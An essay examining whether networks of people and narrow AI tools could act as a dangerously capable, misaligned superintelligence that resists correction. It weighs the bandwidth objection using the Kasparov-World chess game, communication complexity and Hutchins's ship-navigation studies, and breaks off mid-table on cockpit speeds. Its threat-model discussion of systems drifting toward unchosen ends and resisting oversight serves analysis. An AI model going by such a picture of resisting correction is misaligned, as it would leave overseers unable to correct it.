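# Can networks of humans and narrow AI tools act as a misaligned superintelligence?

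## The question and the five premises behind a yes

A hybrid network is a system of people and AI tools that pass information and work to one another. One example is a home-insurance company with four hundred staff and four AI tools, each from a different supplier. One tool forecasts claims by postcode, one sets renewal prices, one drafts letters to customers and one ranks job applicants. The tools are not connected to each other, and staff carry results between them in meetings, spreadsheets and emails.

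Suppose that after some years this company charges its most loyal customers, many of them old, far more than it charges new ones for the same cover. Nobody decided on this. The pricing tool picked up from the records that people who have never switched insurer put up with increases. Managers kept the letter templates that led to the fewest phone calls, which happened to be the ones where the increase was hardest to spot. The hiring tool, trained on past appraisals, favoured call handlers who finish calls quickly, so fewer complaints reached the log that the board reads. If a regulator asks who is responsible, every department can truthfully point to a sensible decision of its own.

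A misaligned superintelligence is usually pictured as a single machine that is far more capable than people and pursues goals they would reject. The question is whether a hybrid network could amount to the same thing without such a machine inside it. The insurer is a poor candidate as it stands. Its behaviour is flawed in a way no member intended, and outsiders would have some trouble correcting it, but it is no more capable than an ordinary insurance company. Capability, misaligned goals and resistance to oversight are separate properties, and a network may show one strongly and another hardly at all.

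### Tools, agents and channels

A narrow AI tool does one kind of task when someone asks it to, and sets no goals of its own. A general agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many kinds of task. The difference is one of degree, and it has several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Goal complexity runs from a single goal with a direct route to it, at level 1, up to goals that the system generates for itself. Generality at level 1 is mastery of one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks; level 2 covers a family of related tasks; level 3 covers several domains that require different abilities; level 5 covers everything a human mind can do. They place four well-known systems on these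 scales as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with access to software tools) | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The Waymo car is narrow but not much of a tool. It only drives, but it does so without a human driver and balances speed against safety and comfort as it goes. ChatGPT-3.5 can address many subjects but is more of a tool, because it responds only when a person types something.

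This complicates the case of the insurer's drafting tool. In 2026 such a product is quite likely to be a general language model that the supplier has restricted to one job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this, since on their account the same model's profile can differ hugely depending on its environment and equipment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, likewise treats an agent's autonomy as a matter of how someone has configured the system. So "narrow" describes the role a system plays in the network. If the drafting tool is given a web browser, a company credit card and a standing instruction to keep customers, it is no longer narrow, even though the underlying model is the same.

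By December 2026 many AI systems are general agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, covers models already open to the public. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on work that can't be checked automatically. When METR tested them on designing new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Even with this weakness, a system that can do a week's work on a software project is not a narrow tool.

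A company that wanted the most capable network would therefore include general agents. Leaving them out works like a control in an experiment. If a network with a general agent does something remarkable or terrible, the agent may account for all of it. If people are the only general reasoners, anything the network does beyond what they could do alone has to come from the tools' special skills and the way the network combines them with human work. A yes for narrow tools would probably also apply to networks with general agents, at least with respect to capability, but a no would not carry over.

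The channels in a network matter as much as its members. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries per second, which is separate from the delay before a message arrives. A van full of hard drives has far more bandwidth than a phone call, even if it takes a day to arrive. At the insurer, nearly every link between two tools depends on a person reading and typing, so bandwidth is low throughout. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind on what might follow human-level AI, remark that low bandwidth typically limits how far human organisations can centralise decisions and often forces these organisations into deep hierarchies.

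Finally, a misaligned network is one that steadily produces outcomes that the people affected would reject, whether or not any member intends them. "Steadily" excludes accidents, such as one bad batch of renewal prices. The definition refers to "the people affected" because the members may be content with the outcomes, as the insurer's shareholders presumably are. That phrase is also the weak part of the definition. New customers get cheap cover at the expense of old ones, and it is not obvious whose rejection should count, or whether it should count before or after they have heard the company's reasons.

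The gap between members and whole also appears in research on groups made up only of AI systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that agents which are each aligned, meaning that each behaves as people want, can still produce a misaligned collective. Part of its evidence is that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision, even with the same models and prompts. It concludes that if groups need a separate notion of alignment, a guarantee about a single model does not carry over to the group, which seems right. But this evidence comes from AI agents interacting with each other. A company in which people work between the tools has more chances to notice when the group's behavior is getting worse, and also more ways to explain it away.

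### How high the bar for superintelligence is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that far outperforms any existing cognitive system, including human organisations, across many very general domains.

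If a network of people and narrow tools ever qualified as a superintelligence, it would be a collective one. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists three limits of this form. The task must split into parts that members can do in parallel, members spend effort communicating, and no part gets done faster than a member can do it. In the notes' example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so the forms differ in "direct reach" but share the same "indirect reach". A network that used its indirect reach to build a general agent would fall outside this report's question, which is about networks of humans and narrow tools.

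Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by comparison with what already exists, so today's companies fall short of it. Of his three forms of superintelligence, though, it is the one companies come closest to, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more concretely and, on breadth, more strictly. An artificial superintelligence must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. The system should reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth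 of the time or less. Without a limit on their technology, the experts could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the question.

Most existing firms fail this test by definition. Without its newer software, the insurer is one of the groups of people the definition already counts, so it cannot outperform the best of them. Adding ordinary office software released since 2010 hardly changes that. The argument is less clear-cut for the few employers with hundreds of thousands of staff and very good computers, but they still lack the required breadth. A retailer that is superb at moving goods has no particular ability in protein chemistry. Genewein and colleagues likewise exclude AlphaGo because it is superhuman at only one thing.

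A hybrid network can therefore meet the definition only through its newer tools, or by organising people better than the well-coordinated group the definition uses for comparison. The second seems unlikely. One of the four routes to superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* is through collectives, but their members are human-level AI agents, which the restriction to narrow tools excludes.

But neither yardstick measures danger. A network could do catastrophic harm in finance or weapons research and be useless at everything else. So a person who answers yes may mean that such a network could be a superintelligence in the full sense, or only that it could be capable enough to be dangerous. The second claim is much easier to defend, and the argument below reaches only that claim on its own.

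### The argument

The affirmative case runs like this:

1. Cognition can spread over slow channels, so that people and tools linked by speech, text and records do thinking together that none of them does alone.
2. Spreading it can yield more than the best member has.
3. AI tools can raise the result to a dangerous level.
4. The network can move towards ends that its members do not hold.
5. The network can resist correction.
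6. Therefore a hybrid network can be dangerously capable, misaligned and hard to correct, with no single mind in charge.

Each premise is a claim about what can happen, so it is fairly easy to support with a single good example. But the examples might all be different networks, and then the conclusion would not follow. One could grant that some teams think together, that some companies drift towards ends nobody chose and that some bureaucracies are nearly impossible to reform, and still doubt that any one network does all of this at a dangerous level of skill. Some of the premises may even conflict. A network without a centre is hard to correct because there is nobody to instruct, and for the same reason it may be unable to pursue anything for long. Evidence for the individual premises therefore supports the conclusion only if there is also some reason to think that they can all be true of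 the same network.

A yes strictly requires all five premises to be true. If one is false, how much of the argument still holds depends greatly on which one it is.

If premise 5 is false, people can find and repair whatever such a network does wrong. The network might still be very capable and misaligned for a while, and it could do a lot of harm before people correct it. But the worry would be smaller, of a kind that regulators and courts already deal with. This would weaken the case for worrying, but defeat it only for someone who feared a permanent loss of control.

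If premise 4 is false, every end that the network serves is an end of some member. The network could still be misaligned by the definition above, because a manager may want to overcharge old people and have four hundred staff to help. But that is misuse, a familiar problem in which someone is responsible, and the case would lose its claim that no mind need be in charge. The premise could also fail in part. Overcharging might be only a by-product of many small choices, which stops when someone changes one of them. It would look more like an end if the regulator banned the loyalty premium and, without anyone planning it, the same money started to come in as an administration fee. A network that yields only by-products is less alarming than one that restores the overcharging by another route, so a partial failure also weakens the case.

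The two meanings of yes depend on premise 3 to different degrees. If AI tools add nothing important to a well-run group of people, the network cannot be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' yardstick, for the reason already given. The conclusion that it could be dangerous would still hold, but would be less interesting, since human organisations have done terrible things without any AI. There is some reason for caution about this premise. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of research on mixed groups of people and AI, describes the effect of adding AI as non-monotone, which means that more of it can make a group worse. It also warns that the evidence is new and comes largely from small, short-lived studies. Others expect much more from combination. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence appears first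 in a group of AI agents with complementary skills.

Premise 2 depends on what one compares the network with. If the network never does better than its best member, it is no more capable than one able person or one narrow tool, and the case for a yes fails. If it beats its best member but does no better than the same number of people working separately, the case survives, but only because the network has many members. Such a network could still do plenty of damage, but saying that it thinks would add nothing. A reader's comment beneath AISafety.info's article draws this line by distinguishing parallel superintelligence, which is just a lot of the same intelligence at once, from the collective kind, where somebody or something also organises the work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. Only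 that diversity gives much reason to expect a network to outperform the same number of people working separately.

A complete failure of premise 1 would do the most damage to the case for a yes, because premises 2 and 3 depend on it. The insurer would just be four hundred people and four programs thinking separately and sending each other notes. A partial failure would do less damage. If cognition can spread only over tasks that split into nearly independent parts, a network could never be superhuman at virtually everything, but it might still be dangerous wherever the work divides well. The most common objection to the whole idea targets this premise. Its strong form leaves no room for a partial failure, because it holds that agents that exchange so little information per second cannot do the thinking of one large mind, however many of them there are.

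## The claim that thinking needs high internal bandwidth

The best argument for the bandwidth objection starts with companies, the most capable networks of people that most of the public deals with.

A large company is superhuman at some kinds of work. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner nearly as good as the ones the company builds. The work comes apart into wings, cabin, wiring and so on, and thousands of people can do it at once so long as they agree on how the parts will meet. Now suppose that in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft had challenged the world champion at Go. The sensible plan would have been to find the best Go player on the staff and let that person play. The other employees could have added very little, and the company would probably have lost. (The date matters. Since AlphaGo a company could simply run a program, but then the program would be doing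 the thinking.)

Corporate strategy seems more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies often make strategic choices that their smartest employee, and sometimes their own chief executive, could have improved on. Prediction markets can combine people's forecasts of near-term events: people bet on outcomes, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Nobody has found a comparable way to combine strategic judgement.

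The case also compares machines with companies. Adding people to a company doesn't make any single step faster, as with the ten people searching the internet. A company can also only hire more people and have them talk to each other, whereas the builders of a machine could enlarge a single mind whose parts exchange information at very high rates. If some problems need a single mind with high internal bandwidth, the machine could solve problems that no company could.

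The argument depends on that "if", and the examples support it less than they seem to. The Go match is a thought experiment. Bad strategy has other explanations, since managers also hide bad news and protect their careers, and a faster channel would not make them more candid. People on this side of the argument cite one real contest, a chess game that a crowd lost to one man, but the details of that game are more helpful than its result.

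### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, began an internet game against the World, a team anyone could join. Under the plan in Microsoft's *Kasparov Makes First Move* (1999), four teenage experts would suggest moves and visitors to a website would have 24 hours to vote on them. According to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), voters actually had 18 hours. Kasparov's move and the experts' advice appeared at three in the afternoon, New York time, and voting closed at nine the next morning. The World played the move with the most votes.

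A vote carries very little information. A typical chess position has around thirty legal moves, so one vote conveys at most about five bits, and each voter could cast one every two days. *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen's essay on how the team worked, reports that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov had played a similar game against internet voters and won easily.

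The World of 1999 also had a discussion forum, which made a large difference. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), an insiders' account, puts the number of voters at about 5,000. It estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the coaches' suggestions, while a core of 10 to 20 people became the forum's regular and respected analysts. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old coach, connected this core with the voters. She read the forum, corresponded with grandmasters and kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each line. Anyone could check the tree to see which lines somebody had already refuted, and work on a different one.

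The World's ideas came from several sources. Krush found its tenth move herself, a queen move that nobody was known to have played in that position. She showed it to two trainers, posted it on the forum and e-mailed another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz, who also recommended it. Kasparov later called it "a great move". On move 16, Krush was studying two other ideas when the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman wrote to her, correctly, that she had misjudged one of them. This turned her attention to the move that the World then played. Three moves later, the forum found a flaw in analysis by Khalifman's chess school.

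From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World always played the move Krush recommended, though the vote was sometimes close. On move 26, the other three coaches agreed on a different move, and hers won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14.

By then the game was level, and it stayed roughly so for a long time. After fifty moves each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn for Kasparov and two for the World, and perfect play would have led to a draw. Krush, Regan and Hodges analysed this ending in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, using tables that Peter Karrer compiled after the game. The tables give the perfect move for every position once one of the World's pawns has gone. The World lost the draw on move 54. Marko and Haworth note that Kasparov's forced win would still have taken another 83 moves against the best defence, and that he did not find it in his analysis immediately after the game.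 But the World defended badly and resigned after move 62, four months after the game began.

The World lost the draw on move 54, with a move that Krush and many on the forum had recommended. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have held the draw. Many of the World's players instead blamed mishaps on moves 51 and 58. On move 51 the forum's choice narrowly lost the vote, and some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. But complete tables for such endings, which did not exist in 1999, show that the position was still a draw after that move. On move 58 Krush's advice reached Microsoft too late for the staff to post it, and a move that the forum knew to be bad won by 49 per cent to 44. The tables show that Krush's preferred move would also have lost, only more slowly.

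Low bandwidth does not explain this well. After move 10 the organisers had asked the coaches not to coordinate their advice, so Bacrot and Krush worked apart. The team lacked a link between them, and even a slow one would have been enough to send Bacrot's reasons, which would have fitted into a short e-mail. Krush might still not have believed them. On move 58, the late message contained only one chess move and some analysis, so the problem was delay rather than bandwidth.

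Kasparov had two human advisers and strong chess programs, and he read the World's forum during the game, so the contest was not quite one mind against many. The World also used chess programs, which makes it an early hybrid network. The programs were useful for much of the game but nearly worthless in the queen ending, which was too deep for them to search and still had too many pieces for the endgame tables of the time.

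A chess player who commented under Nielsen's essay thought that Krush, Khalifman and a few others did the thinking, while everybody else followed and contributed almost nothing. The commenter added that Kasparov's gift for fast calculation counts for less when players have a day or more for each move, and that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together should then be favourites against him. Nielsen answered that many people had made small contributions, all of which Krush channelled. The commenter is probably closer to the truth about how many people contributed. Another reader, who had voted in the game, recalled that by move 18 it was pointless to look at anyone's advice but Krush's.

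Still, even if only twenty people mattered, they were spread over several countries and worked by forum post and e-mail. None was as strong as Kasparov, but together they kept a draw within reach for 53 moves. We can't tell from one game at this pace how much of that came from combining their work and how much from having plenty of time, but the game is weak support for the bandwidth claim.

### Three different claims

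Part of the difficulty is that the bandwidth claim can mean any of the following:

- No thinking can spread over slow channels.
- Some tasks do not divide, and on those tasks a network with slow channels cannot match one well-connected mind.
- Spreading a task always costs something.

The Boeing example is used to support the bandwidth claim, but it is a counterexample to the claim that no thinking can be spread across people. A defender might answer that the engineers do all the thinking and the company merely assembles the results. But in some cases, no member does the relevant piece of thinking. Vélez, Christian and colleagues (2023) describe one such case, taken from statistics, in *How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*. Each person in a population holds a single hypothesis. Each newcomer looks at some new evidence, asks people at random until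 one offers a hypothesis that fits it, and adopts that hypothesis.

Suppose a hundred people have views about what caused a damp wall. Fifty blame the roof, thirty a pipe and twenty a window. Newcomers who know that the roof is sound each ask people at random until someone says "pipe" or "window", then adopt that answer. About 60% of the newcomers end up blaming the pipe and 40% the window. Probability theory gives the same proportions for someone who starts with odds of 50, 30 and 20 and then rules out the roof. The model shows that a group can carry out a calculation while its members exchange almost no information, since nobody works out a probability and every answer is a single word. The result is exact only for an infinite population, and the model describes how people might reason together without establishing that they do. Edwin Hutchins's field studies of ship navigation provide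 real cases.

At the other extreme, hardly anyone would deny that spreading a task costs something. Vélez and colleagues list the costs of writing their own paper together. The five of them had to agree on the main points, avoid editing the same passage at once, cope when someone did not reply, and send e-mails to find a time for a call. They conclude that thinking together makes sense when the gain in computing power outweighs such problems. That is surely right, but it is no objection to hybrid networks. A network of four hundred people could waste nine-tenths of its effort and still do the work of forty. (Sometimes less communication even makes a group better at its task.)

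The remaining claim is that some tasks cannot be divided. The Go example supports this claim if it supports any, and of the three claims, only this one is both plausible and a threat to the case for dangerous hybrid networks. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola 2012), a paper on the idea of joining brains directly, gives a better example. There might be a connection between economics and physics that only a person with deep knowledge of both would notice. An economist and a physicist could find it by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the effort. A joined mind could notice the connection without looking for it.

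### What more people cannot speed up

Steps that must be done in order limit how much time dividing the work can save, however good the channels between workers are. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and five of those hours are steps that must follow one another, such as reading the result of one test before choosing the next. The other 95 hours can be split evenly among any number of people. Ten people would finish in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under six and a thousand in about 5.1, but no number of people could finish in less than five.

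In general, if a share *s* of the work is serial and *n* people split the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*).

As *n* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*s*, so a serial share of 5 per cent caps it at 20. This rule is called Amdahl's law.

The formula has no term for bandwidth. The thousand people would still need five hours even if they could read each other's minds, while a machine that thought a hundred times faster than a person would finish the same serial steps in three minutes. So the law supports the point that adding people does not speed up serial steps, but the machine's advantage comes from thinking faster, which does not necessarily require high internal bandwidth. The law also does not measure quality, and a job that takes five hours may come out just as well as one that takes three minutes.

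Bandwidth does matter for the time people spend talking to each other. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If each pair needs ten minutes of conversation a week to stay in step, each person spends an hour and a half a week talking in a group of ten and sixteen and a half hours in a group of a hundred. In a company of four hundred, each person would spend sixty-six and a half hours, which leaves no time for other work.

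Companies avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. If one person in a hundred coordinates the other ninety-nine, 99 links are enough. Krush played a similar role on the World team, where her analysis tree meant the others didn't have to follow every argument on the forum. The drawback is that the group then depends heavily on one person. By move 58, the World team was depending on Krush, a schoolgirl who had stayed up as late as she could waiting for Kasparov's move.

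### A million facts each

People convey about 39 bits a second in speech, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a statement from CNRS, the French national research organisation, about a comparison of 17 languages. The researchers multiplied the information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, by the number of syllables spoken per second. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly, so the products are nearly equal. Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, reports an estimate that even a fast typist, at 120 words a minute, conveys only 10 bits a second. The methods differ, so the gap between the two figures may not mean much, but both are tiny compared with the speed of any computer network.

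Whether 39 bits a second is enough depends on the question. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao began in 1979, is the study of how many bits people or machines must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the information. It leaves out thinking time, so it is a good way to isolate the effect of the channel.

If two analysts each had a list of answers to the same million yes/no questions and could talk only by telephone, one would need about seven hours to read the whole list to the other at 39 bits a second.

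Suppose the analysts only want to know whether their lists are identical. Before the call, they each receive a copy of the same book of random numbers, which they use to select about half of the questions at random. Each analyst counts the "yes" answers among those questions, and one tells the other whether the count is odd or even. If the lists are identical, the counts are always both odd or both even. If the lists differ, there is exactly a one-half chance that one count is odd and the other even. To see why, consider one question on which they disagree, and suppose the selection from the other questions is already fixed. Including the disputed question adds one to only one analyst's count, which changes whether the counts are both odd or both even. Leaving it out changes neither count. The question has a one-half chance of being included, so the analysts have a one-half chance of detecting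 the difference.

Each further round uses a fresh random selection and halves the chance of missing it. After 40 rounds, the chance is less than one in a trillion, and the analyst on the telephone has sent 40 bits, which takes about a second.

Now suppose they want to know whether there is any question to which both have answered "yes". Computer scientists have proved that every method requires them to exchange on the order of a million bits in the worst case, even if they share random numbers and accept a small chance of error. A single shared "yes" could be anywhere on the lists, and no short summary of one list reliably preserves what the other analyst would need to find it. Other questions fall in between, and their difficulty depends on how precise the answer has to be.

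| What the analysts want to know | Bits they must exchange | Time at 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the other's list | 1,000,000 | about 7 hours |
| Whether the lists are identical | about 40 | about 1 second |
| How many answers differ, to within about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 4 minutes |
| How many answers differ, to within about 1,000 | on the order of a million | hours |
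| Whether they share any "yes" | on the order of a million, at worst | hours |

To get the rough count of differences, they can compare 10,000 answers chosen at random and scale up, as a pollster would. If they want more precision, they soon have to compare most of the list.

The limit therefore depends on the task. Some tasks provably do not divide, whatever one thinks about companies and Go, but the proof concerns the worst case, and real knowledge is seldom like that. If each analyst had only a hundred "yes" answers, one analyst could read out the positions of theirs on the list in 2,000 bits, which would take under a minute. Looking for a shared "yes" is rather like looking for a link between economics and physics, since neither expert knows which parts of their own knowledge will matter to the other. But the experts can narrow the search by starting with chapter headings.

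The chess game fits this picture too. Someone may need all night to find the flaw in a line of play, but the refutation is often a few moves long and easy to check. Slow channels suit this kind of work well because it takes a lot of thinking but only a short message has to be sent. Such work is also common outside chess, for example in debugging software or looking for a fault in a design.

Even the bad cases are feasible at this scale, because two people can talk by telephone for seven hours in a day. Talking becomes impractical when the lists are much longer or keep changing. At 39 bits a second, a billion facts would take nearly ten months of non-stop talk. If every step of a problem required a fresh comparison of everything both analysts knew, they would never finish, although one large mind that held both lists could.

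### A brain is also a network

A common reply to the bandwidth claim is that slow links are no obstacle to thought, since a brain is itself a network of slow parts. *Time is of the essence* (1994), a paper on the two hemispheres of the brain, puts the one-way delay along an average fibre between the temporal lobes at over 25 milliseconds, so a signal can go across and back fewer than twenty times a second.

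This decisively answers anyone who believes that no thinking can spread over many parts, but it is a much weaker argument about companies, because it confuses delay with bandwidth. Sotala and Valpola put the number of fibres between the brain's hemispheres at 200 to 250 million. This figure isn't a rate in bits per second, but if each fibre carried just one bit a second, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, the bundle would carry five or six million times as much as speech. A brain makes up for slow signals by sending huge numbers of them in parallel. People can't do the same by holding a bigger meeting, since each of them can follow only about one speaker at a time.

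The reply gets stronger if the brain doesn't need most of those fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut the bundle to treat severe epilepsy, and after a complete cut the hemispheres can no longer share much of their information. A patient holding a comb in the left hand can use it but cannot say what it is, because the left hemisphere, which controls speech, doesn't receive the sensations from that hand. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient whose surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. The researchers expected a good deal of disconnection, but six years after the operation they found none, and scans showed the two hemispheres in full synchrony. They suspect that the brain had rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres.

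So a mind can lose most of its internal bandwidth and apparently still work as one, at least if it has years to adapt. This is substantial evidence against the idea that unified thought needs anything like 250 million fibres. But it comes from only one patient, whose remaining link could still carry far more than speech. If as little as one per cent of the bundle survived, that would leave 2.5 million fibres, which would carry about 64,000 times as much as speech, again assuming one bit a second for each fibre. The split-brain studies offer no evidence about the huge range between that and a telephone call.

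The brain also seems to limit how much it sends between its hemispheres. *Time is of the essence* conjectures that the hemispheres came to specialise because of the delay between them, since detailed calculations that have to be quick work better inside one hemisphere than across two. If so, the brain divides its work much as Boeing does, at the places where little has to cross. A hybrid network can do the same, but any part of the work that can't be divided has to fit inside a single member, either one person's head or one narrow tool.

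## Thinking spread over a ship's bridge and a cockpit

One way to find out how much of a job one person has to hold in mind is to watch people do it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins did this on US Navy ships in the 1980s. In November 1980 he was aboard a ship to study its engineers, but on the bridge he found himself watching the team that worked out the ship's position. He went back to sea in 1984 to study navigation. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls that he set out to study how individuals think at work, and saw only after his first spell at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team.

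Hutchins's approach, distributed cognition, treats a team and its instruments as one system that stores, transforms and passes on information. Researchers follow a piece of information from place to place and note who says it, who writes it down and what each person or instrument does to it. This takes long observation, recordings and knowledge of the trade (Hutchins had navigated racing yachts). *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) defends studying such a large unit. It argues that a process counts as cognitive because of how its parts work together, whether or not they are all in one brain. The large unit also has a practical advantage, because researchers can read a ship's log directly but have to infer what is in a person's memory.

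### One position fix

Much of the book is about a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the USS Palau (he changed the names of the ship and its crew). Near land, the crew usually worked out the ship's position every three minutes.

Two bearing takers stood outside, one on each side of the ship. Each had an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale that the ship's gyrocompass kept lined up with true north. At a signal over the phone line, they sighted three landmarks that the team had chosen beforehand and read off the bearing of each, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They reported the numbers by phone to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. The plotter stood next to the recorder and used a protractor with a long arm to draw a line on the chart through each landmark, along its bearing. The three lines formed a small triangle that marked the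 ship's position. Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, say the full team had up to ten people and note that none of them was aware of everything going on at any moment.

Very little information passed between these people. A bearing is one of 360 numbers, so it carries about 8.5 bits, and the three bearings in a fix carry about 25. Over three minutes, that is about one bit every seven seconds. Speech at 39 bits a second could carry about 7,000 bits in the same time. The sailors also had to name landmarks and repeat numbers, so more than 25 bits went over the phone line, but the ship's position depended only on the 25 bits in the bearings.

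The chart did much of the rest. Suppose it shows a landmark *a* miles east and *b* miles north of some reference point, and the landmark's bearing from the ship is θ. Then the ship's position (*x*, *y*) satisfies

(*a* − *x*) cos θ − (*b* − *y*) sin θ = 0.

Two bearings give two such equations, and solving them gives the position. The plotter solved them without algebra by drawing two lines and looking at where they crossed, and used the third line as a check.

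Taking fixes three minutes apart also simplified the arithmetic. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, describes the three-minute rule, under which the yards a ship covers in three minutes, divided by 100, give roughly its speed in knots. A ship that covers 1,500 yards between two fixes is therefore doing about 15 knots. With a four-minute interval, someone would have needed a calculator or a special slide rule. Hutchins argues that such tools replace a hard task with one that people already do well, such as lining up an edge or reading a scale, rather than making people better at calculation. Each step in the fix was therefore, in his words, "a trivial task for the person who performs it".

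The chart is also why so few bits were enough. Surveyors had spent years measuring where the landmarks were, and the crew received all the results on paper before the voyage. Like the van full of hard drives, the chart took a long time to arrive but carried far more information than the phone line. The two analysts comparing a million answers by telephone had a similar advantage, since each already had a copy of the same book of random numbers. So the Palau is good evidence that people can work something out together over a slow channel if they share a lot of information before they start, but weaker evidence about people who would have to exchange most of what they know while working on the problem.

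### Losing the gyrocompass

One day, as the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. The bearing takers could then measure only the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, someone had to add the heading shown by the magnetic compass and two corrections. Deviation allows for the ship's own magnetism, and variation allows for the difference between magnetic and true north:

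true bearing = angle from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation.

For example, if a landmark is 120° clockwise from the bow, the compass reads 40°, the deviation is 2° and the variation is 14°, the true bearing is 176°. That takes three additions, or nine for a fix with three landmarks. Working out the ship's true heading first (40 + 2 + 14 = 56) and adding it to each of the three angles takes only five. The crew also had to settle who would read the compass, who would look up the corrections and who would do the sums, while the ship kept moving.

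Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes what followed as a rather chaotic search through different calculations and different ways of sharing them out. The search ended in a stable arrangement of the kind one would hope a designer would produce. Some of it came from conscious thought, but according to Hutchins the division of mental work was not consciously worked out and arose as people adjusted to what seemed necessary at their own posts. In his account, the organisation discovered the arrangement before any of them did, although they may have understood it afterwards.

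Here is an invented example of how this could happen. Suppose the recorder is adding all four numbers for every landmark and falls behind. The plotter, who is waiting for the next line, starts calling out the heading with the corrections already added, to speed things up. The total number of additions falls from nine to five, though neither of them has thought about it. If the lines then come faster, both will probably keep working that way.

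The evidence is a detailed analysis of one incident, with dialogue that Hutchins took directly from audio recordings. The recordings are good evidence of what people said and did, and in what order, but weaker evidence that nobody had the better method in mind. A sailor could have noticed it and begun to use it without saying so, and on tape this might look the same as unplanned adjustment. "Discovered" is also a generous word for what the organisation did, because people who cut across a lawn can wear a path close to the shortest route without the lawn or the crowd having discovered it.

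Whatever one calls the process, a group can end up with a good procedure that no member designed. The insurer's letter templates came about in much the same way, with a worse result. But the navigators found out within minutes whether their method worked, because bad bearings make lines that don't meet. The insurer had no such quick and plain feedback about what its letters were doing to old customers.

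### Where a cockpit keeps its speeds

On the ship, the team and its tools did a calculation. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins makes a similar argument about memory. He observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits and describes a standard routine from one airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aeroplane's weight. Below that speed, the wing may lose its lift. The pilots therefore need a new set of speeds for every landing, and mistakes can be fatal.

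About half an hour before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. The card lists 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees and so on, down to 128 for landing. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Both then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their airspeed dials. Later, as the needle drops towards a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next slat or flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for that setting and moves the handle.

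By then, neither pilot has to recall a number. The speeds are in several places at once:

| Where | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet | Speeds for every weight | The life of the aeroplane |
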